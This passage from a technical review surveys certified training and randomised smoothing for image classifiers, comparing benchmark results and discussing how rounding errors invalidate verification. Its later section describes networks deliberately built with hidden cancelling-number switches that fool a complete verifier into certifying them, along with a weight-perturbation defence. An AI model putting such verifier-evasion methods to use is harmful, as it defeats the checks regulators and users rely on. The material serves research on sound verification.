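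*TAPS* (2023) splits a network into two parts and trains them together. Intervals bound the output of the first part, and PGD searches the resulting box for the values that give the worst output from the second. The box is too large, but PGD usually misses the worst point in it, so the two errors partly cancel. This depends on the later layers being hard to search. In the two-neuron network the errors would not cancel, because everything after the ReLUs is linear and PGD would find the exact minimum of the output over the box.

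### Intervals on a smaller box

*Certified Training* (2022) proposes SABR, which applies intervals to only a small part of the ball. SABR first uses PGD to find an input with a high loss, then places a box of radius λε around it, with λ between 0 and 1, and shifts the box if necessary to keep it inside the ball. The training loss is the certified loss for this box alone.

Suppose λ = 0.25 in the two-neuron network. If the attack reaches the corner (1, 1), the box is centred on (0.75, 0.75) and both coordinates range from 0.5 to 1. The two ReLUs output at most 2 and 0.5, so the interval bound on the margin is c − 2.5. This is much closer to the true value, c − 2, than the c − 4 computed from the whole ball. But if the attack stays at (0, 0), each ReLU outputs at most 0.5 within the small box, and the result is c − 1, which is too optimistic.

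### Averaging the two losses

MTL-IBP is simpler. Its loss is

α × certified loss + (1 − α) × adversarial loss

where intervals supply the certified loss and α is a fixed number between 0 and 1. For the two-neuron network with c = 2.5, the loss depends on α and on how well the attack does:

| α | Attack stuck at the centre | Attack finds the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 | 0.47 |
| 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
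| 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 1.70 | 1.70 |

When the attack is stuck, α = 0.25 gives a loss of 0.25 × 1.70 + 0.75 × 0.08, or about 0.48, which is close to the true value of 0.47. With α = 0.1, the loss is only about half the true value.

A low MTL-IBP loss therefore does not prove robustness. With two classes, the loss is log 2, or about 0.69, when the margin is zero, so a valid upper bound below 0.69 on the worst-case loss would prove robustness. For the fragile network, with c = 1.5, a stuck attack gives a loss of 0.20 and intervals give 2.58. With α = 0.1, their weighted average is 0.44, which is below 0.69 even though the point (1, 0) is an adversarial example. The SABR and TAPS losses can also fall below the true worst-case loss.

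The guarantee comes from a verifier that analyses the finished network, so it is as valid as for any other network. How much the verifier gains by adding branch and bound to fast bounds depends on the radius. On a CIFAR-10 network trained with MTL-IBP for ε = 2/255, fast bounds certified 51.35% of test images, and branch and bound raised this to 63.24%. At 8/255, it added less than a percentage point.

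*Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, which introduced MTL-IBP, calls a family of losses expressive if a single parameter moves it continuously from the adversarial loss up to the certified loss. SABR is expressive, with λ as the parameter. So are the paper's two other losses: CC-IBP, which averages the score differences instead of the losses, and Exp-IBP, which averages the logarithms of the losses. With careful tuning, these three and MTL-IBP gave broadly similar results. The best α for MTL-IBP was about 0.5 at 8/255, but between 0.001 and 0.01 at 2/255, where branch and bound is more effective.

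The paper also tested whether training with a loss closer to the true worst-case loss produces better networks. It used branch and bound on 100 validation images to estimate each network's worst-case loss, then compared this estimate with the loss used in training. The closest match did not reliably produce the best network. At 2/255, the best results came from losses that were too high, and at 8/255 from losses below the estimate. (The estimate is itself an upper bound, so the losses below it may not have been too low.) Being able to adjust the balance between attacks and bounds seems to matter more than estimating the worst-case loss accurately.

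### What the methods achieve on CIFAR-10

The SABR paper reported that its method beat all earlier certified training methods on the usual benchmarks, in some cases by more than 25% in relative terms, except for one specialised network design at 8/255. Later papers made similar claims for newer methods. But each group chose its own training schedule and verifier, and usually tuned its own method more carefully than the methods it was compared with.

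Mao, Balauca and Vechev tried to correct for this in *CTBENCH* (2024) by retraining the main methods under the same conditions and searching systematically for good settings. Almost every method did better than its published result, and the advantage of the newer ones shrank considerably. Kaulen and colleagues then retuned four of the methods, allowing more settings to vary. Each pair in the table gives natural accuracy, then certified accuracy, in per cent.

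| ε | Method | Earlier paper | *CTBENCH* | Kaulen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | IBP | 66.84 / 52.85 | 67.49 / 55.99 | 69.18 / 55.99 |
| 2/255 | CROWN-IBP | 71.52 / 53.97 | 67.60 / 57.11 | 76.33 / 60.94 |
| 2/255 | COLT | 78.4 / 60.5 | – | – |
| 2/255 | SABR | 79.24 / 62.84 | 77.86 / 63.61 | 80.15 / 64.44 |
| 2/255 | TAPS with a SABR box | 79.76 / 62.98 | 77.05 / 64.21* | – |
| 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 80.11 / 63.24 | 78.82 / 64.41 | 79.87 / 64.54 |
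| 8/255 | IBP | 48.94 / 34.97 | 48.51 / 35.28 | 50.98 / 35.35 |
| 8/255 | CROWN-IBP | 46.29 / 33.38 | 48.25 / 32.59 | 52.47 / 34.41 |
| 8/255 | COLT | 51.70 / 27.50 | – | – |
| 8/255 | SABR | 52.38 / 35.13 | 52.71 / 35.34 | 56.06 / 34.26 |
| 8/255 | TAPS with a SABR box | 52.82 / 34.65 | 49.96 / 35.25* | – |
| 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 53.35 / 35.44 | 54.28 / 35.41 | 54.18 / 35.27 |

\* The better of TAPS with and without a SABR box.

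The last column shows only one setting per method, the one that Kaulen and colleagues chose for comparison with CTBENCH. They argue that single settings are a poor basis for ranking methods, because a developer can usually gain certified accuracy by giving up natural accuracy. Each reported setting reflects a choice about how much of one to trade for the other. They note that CTBENCH often favoured certified accuracy.

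They therefore compared whole trade-off curves. Each curve contains the settings that no other tried setting beat on one measure without doing worse on the other. An optimiser searched for these settings, trying 300 per method and benchmark and using earlier results to choose the next. The search used fast bounds instead of full verification. α,β-CROWN then checked a selection of the best networks, taking up to 1,000 seconds per image.

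At 2/255, only SABR and MTL-IBP appear on the combined curve. SABR generally does best when natural accuracy matters more, and MTL-IBP reaches the highest certified accuracy by a small margin. At 8/255, all four methods appear on the curve, with modest differences between them. The older methods improved partly because Kaulen and colleagues restored a gradual shift from the ordinary loss to the certified loss, which later researchers had dropped as unnecessary.

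### How much of the progress survives?

In the original papers, MTL-IBP beat CROWN-IBP, which uses no attacks, by 9.3 points of certified accuracy and 8.6 points of natural accuracy at 2/255. After the 2026 tuning, the leads are 3.6 and 3.5 points, about two fifths of their original size. The re-tuned CROWN-IBP also slightly exceeds COLT's published certified accuracy, though its natural accuracy is about two points lower. This comparison is somewhat unfair to COLT, which nobody has re-tuned in the same way.

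Certified accuracy has barely improved at 8/255. Plain IBP reaches 35.35% and MTL-IBP 35.27%, though MTL-IBP's natural accuracy is about three points higher. Gowal and colleagues had already certified 32.04% in 2018. MTL-IBP doesn't improve certified accuracy on MNIST at ε = 0.3 either, where it reaches 93.73% and IBP reaches 94.00%.

The combined methods have a clearer advantage on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. At ε = 1/255, re-tuned MTL-IBP reaches 39.75% natural and 30.67% certified accuracy, compared with 30.82% and 22.20% for CROWN-IBP. Adding attacks to the loss therefore seems to help when the radius is small, and the benefit is largest on the hardest of these datasets.

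All these scores are probably somewhat too high, because researchers in this field commonly tune their settings on the test set. Kaulen and colleagues did the same to keep their results comparable, but they also repeated the CIFAR-10 search with a fifth of the training images held back for tuning. At 2/255, each resulting curve was worse than the one from tuning on the test set, and at 8/255 it was worse almost everywhere. Training on fewer images may explain part of the drop. Tuning on the test set affects every method, so the absolute scores are more doubtful than the rankings.

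### Variation between random seeds

Training starts from random weights, so two runs with the same settings produce different networks. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten small MNIST networks that differed only in random seed. Their natural accuracy was nearly identical, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. But at ε = 0.007, α,β-CROWN certified an average of 54.3% of 100 test images, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. For ten networks that detect frost in pictures of Mars, the standard deviation of the certified share reached 11.8 points.

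Le and Cao compared these figures with the largest improvements in 11 papers on certified robustness, which ranged from about 2 to 10 points. None of the papers reported confidence intervals, and Le and Cao concluded that the improvements were likely unconvincing.

That conclusion is too strong for the methods in this section. Le and Cao used ordinary training, which does nothing to make a network's robustness provable. The largest variation on MNIST came at a radius where verification succeeded for about half the images, so small differences between networks could change many results. They also stopped each run when it reached a set accuracy, which helps explain why natural accuracy varied so little. Certified training is much more stable. When Kaulen and colleagues repeated their runs with three seeds, the largest standard deviation was about 0.5 points.

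Variation of that size can't explain an eight-point lead on Tiny ImageNet, but it is large enough to make the ranking of IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP by certified accuracy at 8/255 meaningless for most published figures. A paper that claims an improvement of a few tenths of a point needs to report several runs.

### Learning from robust teachers

Two 2026 papers tried to transfer some of the strengths of adversarially trained networks to certifiable ones through distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher network.

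De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, trained a teacher with PGD and a student of the same design with CC-IBP. The method, called CC-Dist, adds a penalty to the student's loss for differences between the two networks' values just before the last layer. Like CC-IBP, the penalty combines an attack with interval bounds.

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) uses the teacher in the adversarial part of the loss and leaves the interval part unchanged. Its method, AD-CERT, trains the student to give an attacked image the same class probabilities that the teacher gives the original. The difference between two class scores then has a finite target. If the teacher assigns 80% to "cat" and 10% to "dog", the student's ideal score difference is log(0.8/0.1), or about 2.1. The usual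 adversarial loss has no such target, because it keeps falling as the difference grows.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC-IBP, no teacher | 79.83 / 63.51 | 54.13 / 34.89 | 41.31 / 26.45 |
| CC-Dist | 81.59 / 64.43 | 55.18 / 35.05 | 43.86 / 27.61 |
| AD-CERT | 79.21 / 65.08 | 53.69 / 35.84 | 40.06 / 28.19 |

The first two rows are averages over six runs, and De Palma reports confidence intervals. CC-Dist's gains in natural accuracy are larger than the random variation on both datasets, as are its gains in certified accuracy, except at 8/255. The teachers could hardly have passed on provability directly, because a verifier certified only 1.2% of the first 500 CIFAR-10 test images for the teacher at 2/255 and none for the teacher at 8/255. Teachers without adversarial training gave worse results.

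The comparison between the two distillation methods, CC-Dist and AD-CERT, may again depend on tuning. When Melis and colleagues ran CC-Dist in their own software at 2/255, it certified 59.80% of images, 5.4 percentage points fewer than AD-CERT. They used AD-CERT's settings for both methods and acknowledge that further tuning could narrow the gap. AD-CERT's lead over De Palma's own average for CC-Dist is less than a point.

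Better tuning can also improve accuracy about as much as a teacher does. At 2/255, one of Kaulen and colleagues' SABR networks has 81.96% natural and 64.11% certified accuracy, close to CC-Dist on both. On Tiny ImageNet, another has 40.61% and 28.86%, better than AD-CERT on both. Those SABR results come from tuning on the test set, so they don't rule out a benefit from distillation, and De Palma's comparison with CC-IBP is still good evidence that a robust teacher helps. It is not yet known how much a teacher would add to a method already tuned as thoroughly as those SABR networks.

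### Certified accuracy beside empirical accuracy

Even the best certified networks score well below networks trained only to resist attacks. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the highest certified accuracy in these papers is about 19 points below the accuracy under AutoAttack of the most robust network in Croce and Hein's 2020 tests. The best accuracy under AutoAttack on leaderboards such as RobustBench is probably higher by now.

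That comparison mixes several differences. Croce and Hein's leading network was larger and had extra training images, while most of the certified networks here have seven layers and were trained only on the standard training set. De Palma's teacher and student are a fairer comparison because they share a design and a dataset.

| Network (CIFAR-10, 8/255) | Natural | Under AutoAttack | Certified |
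|---|---|---|---|
| Croce and Hein's most robust network | 89.69% | 59.53% | not tested |
| De Palma's teacher | 78.16% | 41.62% | 0% of first 500 images |
| De Palma's student | 55.13% | 36.80% | 35.52% |
| SortNet | 54.84% | not listed | 40.39% |

With size and data held constant, the student's certified accuracy is only about six points below the teacher's accuracy under attack, but its natural accuracy is 23 points lower. For networks of this size, requiring a proof therefore reduces accuracy on unmodified images much more than it reduces robustness. It isn't clear whether this holds for larger networks, because nobody has yet trained a certifiable one that competes with the most accurate networks under AutoAttack.

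SortNet, which Bohang Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2022, gets its guarantee from the network's design rather than from training that combines attacks with interval bounds. No class score can change by more than the largest change to any pixel. A change of up to ε can lower the margin by at most 2ε, so a margin above 2ε proves that no such change can alter the prediction. At 8/255, SortNet certifies about five percentage points more than the combined methods. At 2/255 it falls well behind them, with 67.72% natural and 56.94% certified accuracy. De Palma suggests that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations at the larger radius.

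The gap is wider on ImageNet. *Expressive Losses* cites a network with 57.70% accuracy under attack at ε = 4/255. CC-Dist's certified accuracy is 14.12% at ε = 1/255, on images shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels.

### Using certified training to resist attacks

Interval bounds can also improve adversarial training. Running PGD on every training image takes a lot of computation, so some developers use a single FGSM step instead. This sometimes leads to catastrophic overfitting, in which the network still resists one-step attacks but its accuracy under PGD suddenly drops to almost zero.

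De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024), in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, added a certified loss to training with one-step attacks and tuned it for accuracy under attack instead of for proofs. An 18-layer network trained with plain FGSM at 8/255 collapsed about halfway through training. MTL-IBP, Exp-IBP and ForwAbs all prevented the collapse. ForwAbs is a penalty that limits how far intervals can spread. It takes less compute than the other two and needs only one extra pass through the network.

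They also trained seven-layer networks for longer and measured accuracy under AutoAttack. N-FGSM is a one-step attack with added noise, and the ForwAbs networks used it too, while IBP used no attack.

| Training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | CIFAR-10, 24/255 | CIFAR-100, 24/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 37.76% | 7.13% | 0.23% | 0.02% |
| N-FGSM with ForwAbs | 37.92% | 17.61% | 14.39% | 4.31% |
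| PGD, 10 steps | 40.14% | 21.13% | 15.14% | 6.15% |
| IBP | 29.43% | 21.72% | 16.73% | 3.78% |

IBP's lead over PGD at 24/255 is surprising because researchers usually assume that certified training makes networks less resistant to attacks. But at that radius each pixel can move by almost a tenth of its full range, and random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. IBP is far behind at 8/255, the radius that most papers use, and PGD beats all the alternatives on CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes. Developers may find it more useful that a penalty that takes little compute can keep one-step training from collapsing.

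## What kind of guarantee does random noise give?

The proofs described so far analyse a network's weights, which gets harder as the network grows. Randomised smoothing avoids this analysis by building a new classifier around the network. The new classifier adds random noise to many copies of the input, runs the network on each copy, and answers with the most common class. A theorem guarantees that this majority answer stays the same throughout a ball around the input. The theorem needs only the probability that a noisy copy gets the majority class, so it applies to networks of any size or design. Researchers can't calculate that probability exactly for a large network, so they estimate it by sampling, which leaves a small chance that the guarantee is false.

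The ball here is an ℓ2 ball, so distance is the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, a change of length 1 could turn one value from 0 to 1 or shift 1,000 values by about 8/255 each.

### From votes to a radius

Mathias Lécuyer and colleagues proved the first guarantee of this kind. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, then proved the largest radius that the class probabilities alone can support. Their procedure has four steps:

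1. Make 100 copies of the input, add independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, and find the class that the network chooses most often.
2. Make 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how many get that class.
3. From the count, calculate p, a lower limit on the true probability that a noisy copy gets the class. With the usual error rate of 0.001, this limit is too high at most once in 1,000 runs.
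4. If p is above 1/2, report the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, abstain.

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Since Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, a bare majority gives a radius of 0. Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33, so σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99 give a radius of about 1.16. Sampling lowers the radius slightly. If exactly 99,000 of the 100,000 copies agree, p is about 0.989 and the radius is about 1.145.

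Step 4 treats all the other classes as one class. The full theorem instead uses an upper limit q on the runner-up's probability, and its radius is σ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q))/2. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that this version can certify an input even when p is below 1/2. For example, with p = 0.45, q = 0.10 and σ = 0.5, the radius is 0.29, while the simpler formula gives no certificate.

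### Why the bound holds

If an attacker moves the input by a distance d, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it. The theorem's only assumption about the network is that it gives the majority class to at least a share p of the original cloud. The proof considers the worst network that satisfies this assumption.

Such a network may give other answers on a share 1 − p of the original cloud. It does the most damage if those errors lie where the move increases the density of copies the most, and for normal noise that means as far as possible in the direction of the move. The worst network therefore has a flat boundary at right angles to the move, at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from the original input. After the move, the majority class has a probability of

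Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, this is still 63% at a distance of 1 and falls to 50% at 1.16. Every other network that fits the description does at least as well.

*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) gave a shorter proof. If P is the probability of the majority class, the slope of Φ⁻¹(P) is at most 1/σ. Zakrzewski's grid method and CLEVER have to find such a limit for each network, but here it depends only on the noise level σ.

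The method works well on the two-neuron network with c = 1.5. At the centre, with σ = 0.5, a noisy copy gets the correct class with probability 0.921, which gives the vote a radius of 0.705, close to the original network's critical ℓ2 radius of 0.75. However, the vote is a different classifier from the original network. At (0.74, 0), the original network is right by a margin of 0.02, but about 51% of noisy copies get the wrong class, so the vote is wrong.

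### How sampling limits the radius

Even if every copy agrees, a finite sample can't show that p is 1. With n agreeing copies and an error rate of α, the lower limit on p is α^(1/n). For 100,000 copies and α = 0.001, this is about 0.99993, and the radius is 3.81σ. Reaching 4σ would take about 218,000 copies, and 5σ would take about 24 million.

A larger radius therefore usually requires more noise, which makes images harder to classify. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifiers had a natural accuracy of 67% with σ = 0.25 and 44% with σ = 1. (Their summary table lists σ = 0.5 for a radius of 2, which must be a slip, because the limit at that noise level is 1.91.) *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) shows that increasing σ can also shrink the region of inputs assigned to a class until it vanishes. In one of its worked cases, the largest radius that any σ can certify falls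 as the number of dimensions rises.

### Adding attacks and denoisers

The vote is only useful if the network can classify noisy images, and ordinary networks mostly can't. Cohen and colleagues trained their network on noisy images and certified 49% of ImageNet test images at a radius of 0.5.

Salman and colleagues added adversarial training, in which an attack looks for a nearby input where the vote is wrong and the network trains on noisy versions of that input. The attack averages the network's probabilities over several noisy copies before it calculates the loss. If two copies give the correct class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the average is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Averaging the two losses instead gives 1.20, most of it from the second copy. Cohen and colleagues had tried an attack based on averaged losses and found it ineffective. After training, the usual sampling procedure certifies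 the classifier. The new method raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 to 56%, and ordinary adversarial training of the underlying network did noticeably worse.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, did no training. They placed a published diffusion model, an image generator that has learned to remove noise, in front of an ordinary classifier. The theorem treats the pair as one network, so a denoising mistake can lower p but can't invalidate the proof. Diffusion models normally remove noise in many small steps, but Carlini and colleagues estimated the clean image in one step. This was faster and more accurate, possibly because each extra step adds new noise and destroys information. They certified 71.1% at a radius of 0.5, 14 points more than any earlier method, but only 13.1% at a radius of 3, where the best earlier method had reached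 23.4%.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

A denoised image may be clear but differ from the original. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) trained the classifier on the most harmful of these errors. They drew random noise, adjusted it with a gradient step to raise the classifier's loss on the denoised image, and trained on the result. In *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) instead trained a single network to handle noise and classify in one pass.

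Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, let the noise level σ vary between images. A separate smoothed network sets σ, and its certificate gives how far the input can move without changing σ. The final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii, and the two error rates are added together. They also checked their proofs in Lean.

The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet in per cent. Some figures for the two 2019 methods come from later papers.

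| Method | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 49 | 37 | 29 | 19 | 12 | 500 |
| Salman and colleagues | 56 | 43 | 37 | 27 | 20 | 500 |
| Carlini and colleagues | 71.1 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 29.5 | 13.1 | 1,000 |
| Lei and colleagues | 64.0 | 51.2 | 40.0 | 32.6 | – | 500 |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 74 | 64 | 56 | 40 | 29 | 100 |
| Sun and colleagues | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 | – | not listed |

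Every row except the last uses the best noise level for each radius, so no single classifier achieves all the results in any of those rows. The last row, from Sun and colleagues, describes one system. A ready-made denoiser and classifier with σ fixed at 0.5 did slightly better than that system at radii up to 1.5, but certified nothing at a radius of 2.

Hedayatnia and colleagues have the highest figures, but they tested on 100 images, so the statistical uncertainty is about nine points either way. Their three-point lead over Carlini and colleagues at 0.5 could easily be chance, though the 18-point lead at 1.5 probably isn't. When they compared their method with a version of Carlini and colleagues' whose classifier had trained on denoised images, they led by 6 points at 0.5, 7 at 1.5 and 1 at 2. The choice of classifier matters about as much. When Lei and colleagues reran the 2022 method with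 a weaker classifier, it certified 61.0% at 0.5 instead of 71.1%.

Some papers summarise all radii in one number, the average certified radius. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) proved in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that a trivial classifier can score arbitrarily high on it. They also found that training methods that raised the average made networks less robust on hard images.

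### Disputes over the guarantee

The certificate covers the vote, not the network itself. To get the guarantee, a developer has to deploy the vote, which requires many runs of the network for every prediction, though far fewer than certifying does. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues needed 0.15 seconds to make a prediction from 100 noisy copies of an image and 110 seconds to compute a certificate from 100,000. The classifier abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can still make the classifier abstain often by staying inside the certified radius and pushing the vote close to a tie.

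Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, object that a probabilistic certificate can be a false positive, unlike one from a sound deterministic verifier. An error rate of 0.001 allows an average of up to 1,000 false certificates per million inputs. However, the developer chooses this rate, and lowering it shrinks the certified radius only slightly. When all 100,000 noisy copies agree, going from 0.001 to one in a billion reduces the radius by only 7%, to 3.53σ. These figures assume exact arithmetic, which real computers don't provide.

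The computing time is harder to dismiss. Mangal and colleagues note that researchers typically test smoothing on 1% of ImageNet's validation images because certification takes so long. Mangal's group favours networks with a built-in limit on how steeply the output can change. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reply that the noisy copies are independent, so many processors can share the work, and that smoothing suits almost any network. They add that slope-limited networks can be ten times faster to certify but are less flexible and often have smaller certified radii. Lei and colleagues measured more than 52 minutes per image for one diffusion-based method. Their best model took 1 minute 41 seconds, and a smaller one took 6 seconds with 10,000 noisy copies.

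Other researchers have tried to avoid sampling the network. *Accelerated Smoothing* (Bhardwaj, Kaushik and Gupta, 2024) trains a second model to predict the vote counts, which is fast but gives no formal guarantee. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) approximates the network with a linear formula near the input, derives an approximate distribution of the network's class probabilities, and samples from that distribution. The paper reports 58.2% certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5, in 10.8 seconds per image instead of 123.5.

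Lin and colleagues' confidence limit applies to the approximate distribution, and the procedure makes no allowance for the approximation error, though they call the guarantee formal. Their results suggest the error is very large. For CIFAR-10 networks trained without noise, direct sampling found the vote right on 8.4% of images and certified 0.8% at a radius of 0.5. The approximation gave 85.4% and 81.1%. Direct sampling measures the real vote, so the higher figures can't be certified accuracies for that vote.

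### Every perturbation, or most of them?

A smoothing certificate covers every change to the input within a given radius, not just most of them. Someone could test random points in a perturbation ball and estimate that the network misclassifies only 0.1% of them, but an attacker would look for one of those points. Cohen and colleagues distinguish smoothing from earlier research that used a network's resistance to random noise as a stand-in for its resistance to attacks.

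A smoothing certificate covers every point in the ball, including the worst one. Chance affects the guarantee only through the estimate of p. No change within the radius can alter the majority answer as long as p is a valid lower limit, but the stated radius may be too large if p is too high.

Almost none of the 100,000 noisy copies fall inside the ball they are used to certify. A full-size ImageNet input has 150,528 values, so noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical length of about 194, while the certified radius for p = 0.99 is 1.16. With p = 0.99, the network also misclassifies up to 1% of the noisy copies and may have an adversarial example very close to the original input. The majority vote can still be robust there, because a small region of errors contains too little of the noise to change the result.

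### The problem with ℓ∞ balls

The corners of an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε are ε√d from its centre, where d is the number of input values, so an ℓ2 certificate of radius r covers an ℓ∞ ball of radius r/√d. Cohen and colleagues proved that, with normal noise, the class probabilities alone can't certify any point outside the ℓ2 ball, so they can't guarantee a larger ℓ∞ radius.

In 2020 Avrim Blum and colleagues showed that, to certify an ℓ∞ radius of ε for arbitrary networks, the noise's typical size per pixel must grow in proportion to ε√d, whatever kind of noise is used. In a large enough image, that much noise can drown out the content. Cohen and colleagues had suspected that other kinds of noise might suit other norms, but changing the noise doesn't solve the problem for ℓ∞.

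Higher resolution alone doesn't have to reduce the certified ε. If a network averages each 4 × 4 block of a 224 × 224 image, it cuts the noise to a quarter and can tolerate four times the σ that it could at 56 × 56. The ℓ2 radius and √d both grow fourfold, so the certified ε stays the same.

On CIFAR-10, √d is about 55, so certifying an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of 0.435. At that radius, Salman and colleagues' best classifier had a certified accuracy of 68.2% and a natural accuracy of 86.2%. Both are higher than the deterministic results in the previous section, although the network was much deeper and probably trained on extra data. An ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of 1.74, where their certified accuracy falls to about 25%, compared with SortNet's 40.39% at 8/255.

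On ImageNet, √d is about 388, so ε = 1/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of 1.52. Carlini and colleagues certified 38.1% at 1.5, far above the 14.12% that CC-Dist achieved at 1/255 on shrunken images. But ε = 4/255 requires a radius of about 6.1, twice the largest in the table. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies agreed, certifying that radius would require a σ of at least 1.6, more than the whole range of a pixel.

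## When can a verified result be wrong?

A network can misclassify an input that its certificate covers. The proof is about a mathematical function, but people use a program that runs on a particular chip, where rounding can change the output. The verifier is also a program, and its own rounding errors or bugs can make the proof wrong.

### What the proof is about

"The network" can mean any of these:

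- the exact network, a function that uses real numbers and never rounds
- the network file, usually in the ONNX format, which stores the weights and lists the operations
- the running program, which carries out those operations on actual hardware

Most verifiers read the model file and reason about the exact network it describes, but users depend on the running program. Cordeiro and colleagues write that most verification papers assume a guarantee about the network also holds for the program.

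The file doesn't fully specify the computation. ONNX doesn't fix the order of operations, and its documentation describes convolution, the main operation in many image classifiers, in a single sentence. Software libraries choose between several convolution algorithms, divide sums among processors and merge neighbouring layers to save time. These versions give the same result in exact arithmetic, but their results can differ on a computer, which keeps only about 7 significant digits in the 32-bit format common in machine learning, or about 16 in the 64-bit format.

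Suppose a computer that keeps three digits calculates the margin 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 − 100 − 0.5. The true answer is 0.3.

| Order | Total after each step | Computed margin |
|---|---|---|
| 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 − 100 − 0.5 | 100, 100, 0, −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.4 + 0.4 + 100 − 100 − 0.5 | 0.8, 101, 1, 0.5 | 0.5 |

The network misclassifies the input when the numbers are added in the first order and classifies it correctly when they are added in the second. Ten numbers can be grouped for addition in more than 34 million ways, and a single unit in an image classifier may add hundreds of numbers.

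### Rounding errors in ordinary networks

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, tested MIPVerify, the mixed-integer verifier of Tjeng and colleagues. They trained small networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and took 32 test images from each dataset for which MIPVerify had proved the network robust. They changed the brightness of each image until the proof only just succeeded, then searched the verified ball around it for an input that the network would misclassify when run. They tried this with five of the ways PyTorch can compute convolutions, for a total of 320 cases.

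"Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error" presents adversarial examples for 82 cases in which MIPVerify had claimed that none existed, 16 on MNIST and 66 on CIFAR-10. Winograd convolution, a fast algorithm with relatively large rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the 82.

Jia and Rinard used ordinary networks but altered the images, tuning the brightness so finely that reducing it by a further ten-millionth of the original image's brightness could make the proof fail. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) found adversarial examples within the certified radius of unaltered test images. Its targets included linear classifiers, for which a simple formula gives the exact worst case, so rounding can invalidate a guarantee even when the formula behind it is exact.

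A loose bound can accidentally prevent a false proof of robustness. CROWN, which relies on a relaxation, proved robustness for 29 of Jia and Rinard's 32 original MNIST images but for none of the versions with adjusted brightness, so it produced no false proofs for those versions.

### Networks built to deceive a verifier

Rounding can do far more damage if someone designs the network to exploit it. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) does this with very large numbers that cancel out. In 64-bit arithmetic, 10²⁰ + 2020 − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 10²⁰ − 10²⁰ + 2020 gives the correct answer, 2020. A unit that contains such a sum can appear permanently off in the verifier's calculation but still work in the running program.

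Zombori and colleagues hid a switch of this kind in the MNIST network for which Tjeng and colleagues had measured an exact adversarial error of 4.38% at ε = 0.1. Brightening one corner pixel by slightly more than 0.05 activated the switch and changed the network's answer for any image. The true adversarial error was now 100%, but MIPVerify still reported 4.38%. MIPVerify also gave wrong results for a simpler network built on the same principle, with all three solvers and every setting they tried.

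Zombori and colleagues also found a defence against this trick, which is to change every weight at random by up to one part in a billion. The changes did not affect the MNIST network's accuracy, and about half the time they disabled the switch permanently. In a test where the switch survived, MIPVerify detected the hidden behaviour on 98.3% of test images. Zombori and colleagues expect that other numerical attacks are possible.

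CROWN also wrongly certified a small network that Jia and Rinard constructed, and they found adversarial examples for all five ways of running the network.

These attacks exploit rounding in the verifier's own calculations. Some verifiers based on bound propagation handle this rounding correctly, but in 2025 researchers built classifiers that mislead those verifiers too. The proof for one of these classifiers is correct in exact arithmetic, but when the classifier runs in a particular computing environment, it computes a different function that swaps its classes. The researchers proved that this misleads every sound verifier they knew of.

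A developer who trains a network for internal use has no reason to build one like this, but a supplier who needs a regulator's certificate might. Zombori and colleagues had the supplier's situation in mind.

### False certificates from randomised smoothing

The smoothing theorem assumes that moving the input only shifts the distribution of its noisy copies. On a computer, moving the input also changes which values the copies can take, because of rounding.

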